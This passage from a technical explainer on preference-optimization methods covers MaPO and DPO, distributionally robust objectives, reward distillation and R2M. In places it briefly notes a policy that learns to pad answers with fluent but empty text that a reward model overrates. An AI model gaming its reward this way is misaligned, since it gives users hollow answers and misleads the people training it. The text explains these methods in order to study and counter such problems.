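They conclude that MaPO's advantage over DPO grows with the mismatch. The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from only the three middle tasks, which share a design. The first task uses different measures, and the last has no comparison with DPO. The middle three may also differ in ways other than mismatch. The models that judged the results, Qwen2-VL and GPT-4o, had also filtered the training images.

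Hong and colleagues say DPO struggles because it assumes that the preferred and rejected images both come from the optimal policy, but DPO's algebra needs no such assumption. A more likely reason is that DPO penalizes distance from the reference model even when the task requires it, as when someone trains a photorealistic generator to draw cartoons. A smaller β would weaken the penalty, though Hong and colleagues note that lowering it often harms image quality.

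So dropping the reference model makes sense when the data show what the developer wants the model to produce, but is riskier when they are only a convenient source of comparisons. MaPO's first term would pull a strong model towards UltraFeedback's weaker answers, just as fine-tuning on them did in the previous section. Dropping the reference model also cut training time by 14.5% and peak memory by 17.5%.

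### Preparing for a shift of unknown form

Importance weighting requires a known inference source. A distributionally robust objective requires only a limit on how different it might be, and trains for the worst case within that limit:

minimize over θ the maximum of E_Q[loss(θ)] over every distribution Q in a chosen set around the data

If the set contains every distribution Q that makes no pair more than M times as likely as it is in the data, the worst-case loss is the average over the 1/M of pairs with the highest loss. Suppose 90% of pairs have a loss of 0.3 and the other 10% are hard pairs with a loss of 2. The ordinary average is 0.47. With M = 5, the objective is the average over the worst fifth, half of which are hard pairs, so it rises to 1.15. Training then concentrates on the hard pairs, even if no one knows whether they will be common at inference.

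The pairs with the highest losses in a preference dataset are often mislabelled. If 5% of the labels are wrong and those pairs have the highest losses, they make up a quarter of the worst fifth, so training on only that fifth to protect against shift multiplies the influence of label errors by five. Methods that protect against noisy labels have to do roughly the opposite and give surprising pairs less weight. Yuan and colleagues list robust versions of DPO for both problems, so a developer should check which one a method addresses. Kim and colleagues' version, for example, addresses uncertainty about the labels and would not help with responses from an unfamiliar model.

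Every Q in the set must also stay within the support of the data, so the worst case over the dataset without tool calls contains no tool calls either, however large M is.

### Passing on the reward model's margins

Reward distillation trains the policy to reproduce a reward model's score differences. For two responses y₁ and y₂, it minimizes the average of

(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂) − β log[π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] + β log[π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)])²

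This formula uses no preference labels, so the pairs can be fresh samples from π_ref. The loss then covers the responses that DPO leaves unconstrained. The loss also has a finite target. If the reward model scores two responses two points apart and β is 0.1, their log-ratios should differ by exactly 20, whereas DPO keeps pushing the log-ratios apart when one response always wins.

Distillation also preserves the size of the score difference between two answers, which is lost when a label records only the winner. In the earlier best-of-N example, the reward model scored fluent but empty answers slightly above good ones. If a developer used those scores to pick winners for DPO, every such pair would count as a full win for the empty answer. Distillation would treat each pair as a near tie and leave the relative probability of the two answers almost unchanged.

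But it cannot correct the scores themselves, so the test on fresh pairs should come first, as it should when an old reward model labels new responses.

### Letting the reward model see the policy's internal state

R2M, a 2026 method, addresses the gap that opens during reinforcement learning by giving the reward model the policy's hidden states, the vectors that the policy's network computes as it processes a response. A conventional reward model receives only text.

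Hidden states could help the reward model if they contain information that the text does not. A policy that has learned to pad its answers may represent padding differently from substance, even where the two read alike. But each policy update also changes the hidden states produced by the same response, so a reward model trained on the old ones has to generalize to the new ones or keep retraining. Retraining on the old pairs can teach it what the new hidden states look like for old responses, but not which of two new responses people would prefer.
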